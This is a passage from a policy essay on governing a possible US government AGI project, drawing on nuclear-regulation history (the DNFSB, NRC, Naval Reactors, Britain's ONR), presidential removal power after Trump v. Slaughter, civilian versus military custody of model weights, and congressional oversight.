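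These evaluators would not be government officials, and they could escalate concerns but not veto work. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* comes closer to proposing an official examiner. It argues that government must do the checking at first, because no market of independent private inspectors exists yet, and it calls for a defined procedure for pausing the deployment of a dangerous model. A state project could combine the two ideas by having examiners who work on site, report directly to the board and can halt a run until the board meets.

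For a state project, though, government examiners are useful only if they answer to someone other than the officials who control the project. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office. If examiners in that position learned of a danger, the president's staff could decide whether the board heard about it.

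### Objections to the veto

Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, and also that developers may be able to train such models before anyone can show they are safe. A board that applied the standard strictly would refuse permission, perhaps for years. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the gap may be widening.

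People who fear loss of control would say that a long pause is the right result. But a government that founded the project to get AGI is unlikely to keep a board that refuses everything, so the board would probably last longer if it could approve narrow uses. For instance, it might let a model check old code on isolated machines but forbid it to design its successor. A safety case for a narrow use is much easier to write, because it can rely on the limits around the model as well as on the model's behaviour.

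Another objection is that experts disagree so much about AI risk that whoever appoints the board decides the outcome. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they saw the danger. A board of well-published machine-learning researchers might therefore vote differently from a board of safety specialists on the same safety case. Choosing specialists, as the plan recommends, could lead to accusations of bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have already attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

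No method of choosing the authority's members is neutral. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the thresholds before anyone knows who will apply them, and by requiring members to give written reasons for their decisions. Protection against dismissal would stop a president from replacing sceptical members just before a vote, but the president could still appoint only enthusiasts from the start.

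If staff can halt a training run, a spy or a disgruntled employee could sabotage it by pretending to be worried. The requirement for senior approval limits the time lost. In a 90-day run, a one-hour false alarm wastes about 0.05 per cent of the time, plus whatever it takes to restart. Repeated false alarms would also draw attention to the person raising them. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a more cautious version, in which staff can only request a halt and the auditors must answer quickly, but that could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

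Rivals are a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week halt would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. The United States might keep its lead through a few halts of that length, but not through a year-long pause unless its rival stopped too.

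A lead over a rival is only worth protecting if the project can eventually use it to build something safe. Officials may also misjudge how close the rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had led the project to take too many risks. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who track rivals from the people who build AGI, so that nobody could inflate the threat to justify going faster.

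Anthropic recently showed that a leading developer can choose to delay its own work for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

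The delay comes at the first of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints, but no outside body has a veto. Anthropic chose the standard, will judge whether it has met it, and could start training at any time without permission. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. If a government project paused on the same terms, its director could end the pause as soon as he or she received a report that China was catching up.

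## What nuclear safety regulators show about independence

A safety authority like the one described above needs a government that will let an independent body stop work the government considers vital. Nuclear weapons are the best place to look for a precedent, because the state builds them itself, in secret and in competition with rivals. The United States has an independent regulator that can shut down civilian reactors, but nobody outside the executive chain of command can issue a safety order to its weapons plants. Britain comes closer, because an independent regulator licenses the country's warhead production sites.

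### The Atomic Energy Commission and the 1974 split

From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the American weapons programme. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and also made the commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. Strict rules made reactors more expensive just as the commission was trying to persuade electricity companies to buy them. By the early 1970s its managers favoured a new type of reactor over safety research on the existing ones. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work.

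Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing civilian plants, while weapons work went to a separate agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the power that an AGI safety authority would need. Commercial reactors cannot operate without its licence, and it can order them to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC also regulates reactors that the government owns. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 over safety problems and needed the NRC's agreement to restart them. The first restarted in 1988. One part of the US government therefore waited years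 for another part's permission, although it could still generate electricity from coal in the meantime.

The weapons plants stayed outside this system. The Energy Department ran them through contractors, wrote their safety rules and judged whether the plants complied. Current law still describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites, as quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official.

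### A watchdog without a veto

In 1984 people living near the Fernald plant in Ohio learned that it had been releasing uranium dust and had contaminated nearby wells. Two years later the Department of Energy published papers about large releases of radioactive iodine from the Hanford site in the 1940s and 1950s. By the end of 1988 safety problems had closed the Savannah River reactors, which made tritium for warheads.

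That September Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). According to the GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the urgency of nuclear deterrence had put production ahead of safety, and accidents at civilian reactors such as Chernobyl had eroded public trust. The DNFSB now has about 110 staff and oversees about 100 facilities. Its main features are:

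- five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party
- a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary
- power to investigate, hold hearings and summon witnesses
- public recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing
- yearly reports to Congress on unsolved safety problems

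The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has audit powers and can demand a response to its recommendations, but it has no veto. The secretary of energy can reject any recommendation, and the board cannot write rules, impose fines or order anyone to stop work. Even when it finds an imminent or severe threat, the president makes the final decision.

In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department at first planned to give the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but by 1999 it had dropped the idea.

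### What advice achieved

The DNFSB has made about 60 formal recommendations, more than half of them in the 1990s, and energy secretaries have accepted most of them at least in part. The latest, from January 2024, concerned the movement of radioactive material around the Los Alamos laboratory, which had not analysed accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. The DNFSB does much of its other work by letter. In one letter, it questioned the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River, which relied on workers to notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before it harmed them.

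Advice like this can contribute to a halt. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused most work in the laboratory's plutonium building because of weak protection against accidental chain reactions, a problem that DNFSB staff had been reporting. Some of the work did not resume for years. But the decision to pause was the director's, and a less cautious director could have let the work continue.

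In June 1989, FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of American warheads, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The Energy Department suspended plutonium work there later that year and never resumed production, though the end of the Cold War also contributed to the plant's closure. The contractor pleaded guilty in 1992. The FBI is not an independent regulator, because it answers to the president's attorney general, but the case shows that officials can enforce ordinary criminal law at a secret site if they choose to.

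### Fights over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting what it would share with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they were struggling to get documents about a worker's complaint and about safety at the Los Alamos plutonium building (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that their approach to safety had changed.

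Congress responded by amending the law so that the secretary may refuse access only to people who lack the right security clearance or do not need the information for their work. The two agencies signed an agreement in 2022. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* reported that the department had refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022.

The dispute returned in March 2026, when two senior officials sent the department's field offices a memo calling the DNFSB "an advisory agency". They told staff to withhold draft safety standards and to send headquarters and its lawyers any request that might exceed the DNFSB's authority. They argued that the department has its own duty to keep the sites safe, and that it must protect the confidential deliberations of the president and the secretary. In its April 2026 reply, the DNFSB pointed out that Congress had rejected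 the same position in 2020, when it confirmed the board's right to see internal deliberations.

By July the DNFSB (2026) was telling Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and the secretary had not answered the April letter. The DNFSB could not complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas because officials had stopped supporting it while they considered whether it fell within the DNFSB's jurisdiction. Workers at Pantex assemble and dismantle warheads, so a stray current there could be very dangerous. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

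The problem is that the plants keep running when the department withholds a document. The wording of the law was hardly to blame, because Congress had already tightened it once. If an AGI project needed its safety authority's consent to proceed, and the authority itself decided what evidence it needed, withholding evidence would delay the project instead of the inspectors.

### Empty seats

A government can also weaken an overseer by not appointing anyone to it. The DNFSB needs a quorum of three members to make official decisions. It had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025. Since October 2025 it has had a single member, Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

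The table combines GAO's count of members with what the DNFSB and the trade press have reported about access.

| Period | Members | Access to information |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 at the lowest point | New order restricts access |
| 2021 to mid-2022 | 3 | No refusals |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | No refusals |
| Second half of 2025 | 2, then 1 | No formal refusals, but delays |
| First half of 2026 | 1 | Eight refusals |

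Vacancies cannot explain the whole pattern. The 2018 dispute began when most seats were full, and the DNFSB had already lost its quorum when its July 2025 letter to Congress listed no refusals. The attitude of the department's leaders probably mattered more. But the vacancies gave officials an excuse. In 2026, some argued that they did not have to respond to an agency without a quorum.

Without a quorum, the DNFSB cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its staff still inspect sites and write reports. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes their continuing work on the Los Alamos plutonium building.

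Well-meant rules caused some of the damage. GAO found that nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year for each of the last two members. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had already lost nearly two years of hers when she was sworn in. In 2020, to remove members who worked badly together, Congress also stopped members from staying on after their terms unless they were needed to preserve a quorum. Once the quorum was lost, that exception no longer applied, so the second-to-last member had to leave as well.

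### One strong chief: Naval Reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme seems to contradict the case for separating safety from operations. Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover built up from the late 1940s, is responsible for the design, maintenance and safety of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Its director serves an eight-year term and holds posts in both the navy and the Energy Department. Congress exempted the programme from DNFSB oversight. The navy reports thousands of reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, and the investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster cited the programme as a model for NASA.

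An AGI project could copy some features of the naval reactor programme. The programme's director has technical training, stays long enough to live with the results of earlier decisions, and can overrule people who want a ship back at sea. Safety staff also have more influence when their own chief runs the programme.

But the navy was improving a fairly stable technology and could apply what it learned from each reactor to the next. The director also gains little from rushing, whereas the head of an AGI project might be judged mainly on building AGI first. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person's character. Rickover was known for his strict standards, yet in 1985 the navy secretary censured him for accepting gifts from a submarine builder over many years. If an AGI director's judgement failed, nobody inside a programme built this way could overrule him or her.

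### Britain's two regulators

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which the Ministry of Defence has owned since 2021, makes Britain's nuclear warheads. AWE's main sites need licences from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent body that also regulates civilian nuclear power stations. The ONR can require AWE to get its consent before starting particular operations and can order it to stop unsafe work.

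In 2012 the Atomic Weapons Establishment found corrosion in the steel frame of a building where it made uranium components for warheads. It suspended work there, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation issued a legal notice requiring it to deal with the problem. Britain kept its nuclear deterrent throughout, even though part of its warhead production had stopped for safety reasons and the regulator could enforce its demands.

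The ONR judges whether AWE's buildings and processes are safe, but it does not control the warhead's design. A separate regulator inside the Ministry of Defence covers the weapons themselves and the reactors in submarines at sea, and ministers can give the ONR directions on national security grounds. Britain was maintaining an existing arsenal, so a delay of some months did it little harm. An AGI project that believed it was in a race would put much more pressure on its regulator.

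### The president's power to dismiss

An American version of the ONR would face a constitutional obstacle. Congress has usually tried to make regulators independent through removal protection, which allows the president to dismiss an official only for stated causes, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

For 90 years this protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a hostile member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the causes for removal that the law allowed. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mostly helped Congress and the courts and did not use the president's executive power. Congress later gave members of the NRC the same protection.

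In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair of the NRC, without stating a cause. He had already fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her firing.

The case ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that removal protection for FTC commissioners violates the Constitution. The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to dismiss anyone who uses it. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling unsettles more than a century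 of law and that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal.

The decision directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The NRC is very likely one of these commissions, since it too writes and enforces binding rules.

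Roberts left some cases open. Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and members of a body that uses no executive power may still be protected from removal. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is a special case because of its history, and a new AI authority would have no comparable history. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld protection for the Reserve's governors. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the administration had not let the governor it fired argue her case.

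A safety authority with a veto would almost certainly be using executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its members from removal. This is probably true even though Roberts wrote of agencies acting "against private parties" and this authority would restrain only the government. Deciding whether a federal project may proceed looks even more like managing the executive branch than suing a company does. Congress can probably protect the members of a body that only advises, like the DNFSB.

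Congress also cannot safely enact the removal protection and rely on the court to uphold it. When the court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that rule and leaves the agency's powers in place. Here, that would leave a veto in the hands of people whom the president can fire. Congress could try to prevent this with a clause ending the project's authority to run large training jobs if a court strikes out the protection.

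### What can replace removal protection

An inspectorate that belonged to Congress, as GAO does, could have members whom the president cannot dismiss. It could examine the project and report its findings, but it could not hold the veto. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of GAO determine spending cuts for the president to carry out, because Congress could remove that official. Such a body would also still be subject to presidential influence. The president nominates the head of GAO, and in November 2026 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs was considering Eric Ueland, who had served in Trump's budget office.

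**Fixed terms.** With staggered terms, a new president inherits some members chosen by a predecessor. Without removal protection, though, the president can dismiss those members before their terms end. Expiring terms can also leave a board without members if nobody fills the seats, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows.

**Public reasons for dismissal.** Congress could require the president to give it written reasons 30 days before dismissing a member, giving the member time to testify. A similar rule already covers inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice. A judge later found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them, because the president could give notice and fire them again. The rule makes a dismissal more embarrassing and may delay it, but cannot prevent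 it.

**Work stops when seats are empty.** The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, and that the Senate can withhold consent from nominees. If work also requires the board's consent, these rules could replace much of the independence that removal protection used to provide. If two members of a five-member board with a four-vote rule refuse a training run, the president can fire both, but the run still can't start until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. At the DNFSB, by contrast, every vacancy weakens oversight while the plants keep operating.

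The law would have to bar temporary appointees from voting, or the president could fill the seats without the Senate. Some members might also approve a run to keep their jobs, and a friendly Senate could confirm replacements quickly. Congress would need to set these rules when it creates the project, because a president would probably veto any later bill to add them.

Adding a party cap to the four-vote rule would help when the Senate is friendly to the president. After Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya, the FTC kept operating with only Republican members. A board with both rules could not do that. But a president might still find an independent, or a nominal member of the other party, who would vote as asked.

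## Civilian rather than military control

A safety authority would act mainly at checkpoints, and whoever runs the project would make the decisions in between. People who fear military haste and secrecy want that operator to be civilian. But "civilian control" can mean at least five things, and a project can have some of them without the others:

- a civilian head, so that no serving officer is in charge
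- a civilian agency, outside the defence department
- civilian staff, who can resign when they object to an order, as serving officers often cannot
- civilian custody, so that a civilian body holds the product, which for AGI means the model weights
- civilian purposes, so that the project exists mainly for uses other than war

A project run entirely by generals could satisfy a vague promise of civilian control, because the US defence secretary above them must be a civilian. The secretary must also have been out of the military for some years, although Congress has waived this waiting period three times.

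### What Congress decided in 1946

When the Second World War ended, the US Army still ran the Manhattan Project. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have moved control of atomic energy to a new commission outside the War Department. The Army helped draft the bill, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Serving officers could still have sat on the part-time commission, and one could have been its full-time administrator.

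Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against the bill, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. That December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that kept the armed forces out of the commission. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that General Leslie Groves, the project's head, objected to this exclusion and to civilian custody of the bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board. The House of Representatives wanted one military member on the commission, but Time reported that it backed down in talks with the Senate.

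The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) required the Atomic Energy Commission to consult a committee of military representatives on anything the committee considered relevant to weapons. The committee had no vote, but if it objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could take the matter to the president. An AGI project could copy this arrangement, which would let the armed forces see the work and object to it without commanding it.

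The act created a civilian commission with civilian leaders, and the commission owned the bombs and the plants that made their nuclear material. But a military officer had to head its weapons division, and everything the commission did was subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The president could also order the commission to hand over bombs to the armed forces.

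### How the bombs passed into military custody

The armed forces soon asked for custody of the bombs. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), they argued in 1948 that they needed instant access in an emergency, that the crews who would use a bomb had to be familiar with it, and that a single chain of command should run from the president to the fighting units. The commission's experts replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that looking after the bombs helped researchers improve them. Truman sided with the commission in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

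That decision began to erode within two years.

| Year | Who held the bombs |
|---|---|
| 1947 | The commission holds all of them, about 13 |
| 1949 | Military crews do routine inspection and maintenance at storage sites, under the commission's supervision |
| 1950 | The armed forces may keep bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier |
| 1951 | The Air Force receives a small number of complete bombs on Guam |
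| 1953 | The armed forces may keep matching cores on ships and at overseas sites under full US control |
| 1956 | If a senior commander declares an emergency, the commission's remaining finished weapons pass to the armed forces automatically |
| 1959 | The armed forces hold every weapon dispersed to them, including the most powerful, and the commission keeps a reserve |
| 1967 | The commission agrees to transfer all finished weapons |

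The commission had little real control over the bombs long before its custody ended. Around 1950, one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military staff. When the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, found out in 1951 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for complete bombs, he called the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the request. For some years civilian custodians travelled with the largest bombs. Military officers later took over that job, guarding the bombs from their own services on the commission's behalf.

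Every transfer of nuclear weapons from civilian to military custody was lawful, because Congress had left the decision to the president. The Korean War and a much larger stockpile gave presidents reasons to approve the transfers. A rule that a civilian agency will hold an AGI project's weights would probably erode in the same way unless Congress limited transfers, for instance by requiring a new law for any permanent one. A president might still claim the power, as commander-in-chief, to override those limits in wartime.

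### NASA: separating civilian and military work

Congress took a different approach to space in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a civilian agency, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened that October. The law dedicated American activities in space to peaceful purposes but left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. If NASA and the Defense Department disagreed about which of them was responsible for an activity, the president would decide.

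The Atomic Energy Commission and NASA were both civilian agencies, but the Commission made weapons for the armed forces, while NASA's main purposes were civilian. NASA was never completely separate from the military, as its first astronauts were military test pilots who flew on adapted missiles. But the armed forces and intelligence agencies had their own satellites, so they did not need to take over NASA.

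Civilian and military work would be harder to separate for AGI than for space. A spy satellite and a moon lander are different machines, but the same AI model could design medicines and break into a rival's computers. Congress could give the two kinds of work to different agencies, but both would want the same model weights.

### Is a civilian project safer?

The argument for a civilian project has three premises: military command favours speed and secrecy, AGI will have mostly civilian uses, and rivals will see a military programme as a weapon. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) makes a version of this argument. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen propose an AGI programme modelled on Apollo, NASA's public and civilian-led effort to land people on the moon.

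Civilian agencies can be fast and secret, as the military-run Manhattan Project was. Under the Atomic Energy Commission, the American stockpile grew from about 13 bombs in 1947 to 12,305 weapons in 1959, and the 1946 act made the commission responsible for guarding atomic secrets. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, thought the military's requirements in 1949 were arbitrary, but production rose anyway. The civilian Apollo program was also a race. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, and investigators found serious faults in the spacecraft's design and workmanship.

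Armed forces can also be very careful. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set strict rules for certifying that a submarine's hull and critical systems would keep water out. It has not lost a certified submarine since. But this caution also helps the Navy do its job, which depends on working submarines. The Air Force, by contrast, accepted the risk of keeping bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard because it wanted to be able to retaliate at once. It ended these flights only in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium. An AGI project with orders to beat China would probably have a similar reason to take risks, whether civilians or the military ran it.

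**Civilian uses.** Chessen and Martell argue that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, and that a secret military project would lose the public trust needed for people to adopt it. They are probably right about the range of uses. But Congress also expected atomic energy to transform civilian life, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station did not open until 1957. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission's main customers were the armed forces. An AGI project might likewise start with hacking and intelligence work, because the officials paying for it would want those first. AGI's range of uses is therefore a better argument for writing civilian purposes into the project's founding law than for choosing any particular agency.

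Chessen and Martell expect that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project would reduce the risk of conflict with China. Supporters of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act similarly hoped that civilian control would make a better impression abroad, but the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. China deliberately mixes civilian and military research under a policy called military-civil fusion, so its officials may assume that an American civilian project does the same. A civilian agency could still make cooperation easier. NASA and the Soviet space programme docked two spacecraft in orbit in 1975, which would have been much harder to arrange between two air forces. But China would need evidence of how the United States was using the system, beyond the fact that a civilian agency ran it.

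The argument therefore supports civilian purposes and civilian custody more strongly than a civilian head. Still, a civilian agency has one clear advantage, which is that the armed forces have to ask it for what they want and it can refuse, as the commission did in 1948.

### An Energy Department laboratory or the National Security Agency

The government could plausibly house an AGI project in either the Energy Department or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

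| | Energy Department laboratory | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian head | Yes, the energy secretary | No, a serving general |
| Civilian agency | Yes | No, it is part of the Defense Department |
| Civilian staff | Mostly contractors' employees | Civilians and military personnel |
| Civilian custody of weights | Yes, unless the president orders a transfer | No |
| Civilian purposes | Depends on the laboratory | Mostly no |

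A condition that only places an AGI project in the Energy Department, which seems the obvious civilian choice, would leave a lot undecided because three of the department's 17 laboratories specialize in nuclear weapons. A project at Los Alamos, one of the three, would inherit that laboratory's secrecy and close ties to the armed forces, while one at a laboratory that mostly does open science would start with different habits.

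The NSA would probably guard the weights better than a civilian agency would. But its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking operations. If the NSA built AGI, one officer would hold the weights and command a force that wanted to use them. Rudd has already set up a task force across both organizations to work out how to run companies' models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A civilian agency could instead run the site, and the NSA could protect it without having any right to use the model.

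### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has civilian leaders but controls very little. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists the vice president, JD Vance, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The force still has no statute or budget and answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as Stan reports.

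It does not build models or hold weights, so it is not an AGI project. If it became one, its membership would not determine whether it was civilian. Clayton and Michael are civilians, but they represent the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor says everyone in the administration agrees "we need to win". Curi also reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight of the companies, while Michael is wary of anything that might slow them down.

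The force's clearest public result so far is the companies' December agreement on auditors and internal standards. The force has 120 days to prepare recommendations for the president, which makes them due about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Kupor has suggested that the force may propose dividing AI regulation among existing agencies.

The Pentagon's planning for AGI has a firmer legal basis. The annual defence act for 2026 created a steering committee there to make policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of advanced AI, including AGI (DefenseScoop, 2025). The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the committee to meet at least every three months and report by 31 January 2027. If a crisis led to a government project next year, the Pentagon might have the only detailed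 plan.

### Who would hold the weights and order their military use

For now, companies own the leading American models and the armed forces are customers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A model can run on an isolated network only if its weights are there, so some copies are probably on military machines already. Companies can still refuse some uses, but they may lose business if they do. Under a presidential directive from June, defence and intelligence chiefs are to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the directive's policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

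If the project were at an Energy Department laboratory, the department would hold the weights. Unless Congress had legislated otherwise, the president could order the department to give the armed forces a copy and order the defence secretary to use it. If the project were at the NSA, no transfer would be needed, because the agency is already part of the Defence Department.

The order to use a model might not come from the president. Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, although Eisenhower gave advance permission in 1956 to use them in air defence. By contrast, the defence secretary has reportedly been able to approve many cyber operations since 2018 without asking the president each time. Unless new rules prevented it, a general could probably use an AGI system for hacking under the same arrangement.

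Custody of weights is also harder to enforce than custody of bombs. The commission could check that a bomb it had handed over came back, but an agency that shares weights cannot be sure that the borrower has deleted every copy.

The civilian agency could avoid this by running the model itself and letting the armed forces send it tasks. The agency would then have a record of every use and could cut off access. Commanders would object, much as they did in 1948, that they need a system they know well and can reach in an emergency. In wartime, an enemy might well cut the connection.

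One compromise would follow the 1950 practice of storing bombs separately from their cores. The armed forces could store an encrypted copy of the weights, while the civilian agency kept the key and released it only on the president's written order, which would state the purpose and an end date. The copy would have to run on chips that never reveal the decrypted weights, because otherwise the armed forces could keep using them after the end date. A president might accept this condition because it restrains generals and leaves the final decision with the White House, but for the same reason it would not protect against a reckless president.

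## Oversight by the legislature

Several of the arrangements above restrain generals or project managers but not the president. In the United States, Congress is the main body that can restrain a president. It creates agencies, funds them and can question the people who run them. People who ask for "congressional oversight" of an AGI project may mean different things. Suppose the project plans to train a model ten times larger than its last one. If it only has to inform Congress, it could report the run after starting it. If it has to consult Congress, officials must listen to objections first but can then go ahead. If it needs Congress's consent, the run cannot start until Congress approves it.

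### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to sharing control of a secret weapons programme through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how members used that right to demand information early enough to influence pending decisions. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work.

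The committee also had people who could understand the information it received. It employed about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees ten, and could borrow the commission's experts. Senator Stuart Symington, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, did not know how many atomic weapons the armed forces had until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee's control over the programme grew with time. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain plans, such as sharing secret data with another country, to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave members time to block them. The committee also gained power over authorizations, the laws that permit a programme to operate, while separate appropriations supply the money. The commission's authorization was permanent at first, but it needed a new one for construction projects from 1954 and for everything it did from 1963.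 The committee's senators also handled confirmations. John McCone became the commission's chairman in 1958 only after assuring them that he shared their view of how to run it, and he later sided with the committee even when that meant opposing the president's budget.

Oversight still required effort and agreement among the committee's members. In the mid-1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information that he considered confidential advice to the president, and the committee spent years fighting him. In 1973 a later chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the commission's staff without the committee's agreement and succeeded because the committee was divided.

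The bigger problem for safety is that, from late 1949, the committee pushed a cautious commission to expand its programmes. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Rickover, the head of Naval Reactors, had over it. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Other members of Congress could rarely challenge the committee, because they lacked access to its secret information and both houses usually received the same finished bill.

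An AGI committee whose members wanted to beat China might likewise use its access to press the project to go faster. Congress could reduce this risk by giving a second committee, with different members, the same access and the job of examining safety. It could also limit how long members serve, which it never did for the Joint Committee.

### Programmes that few legislators know about

The Manhattan Project had almost no legislative oversight. Officials hid its funding requests in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved the requests. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, began asking about one of the project's sites. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, by which time the project had cost nearly $2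 billion.

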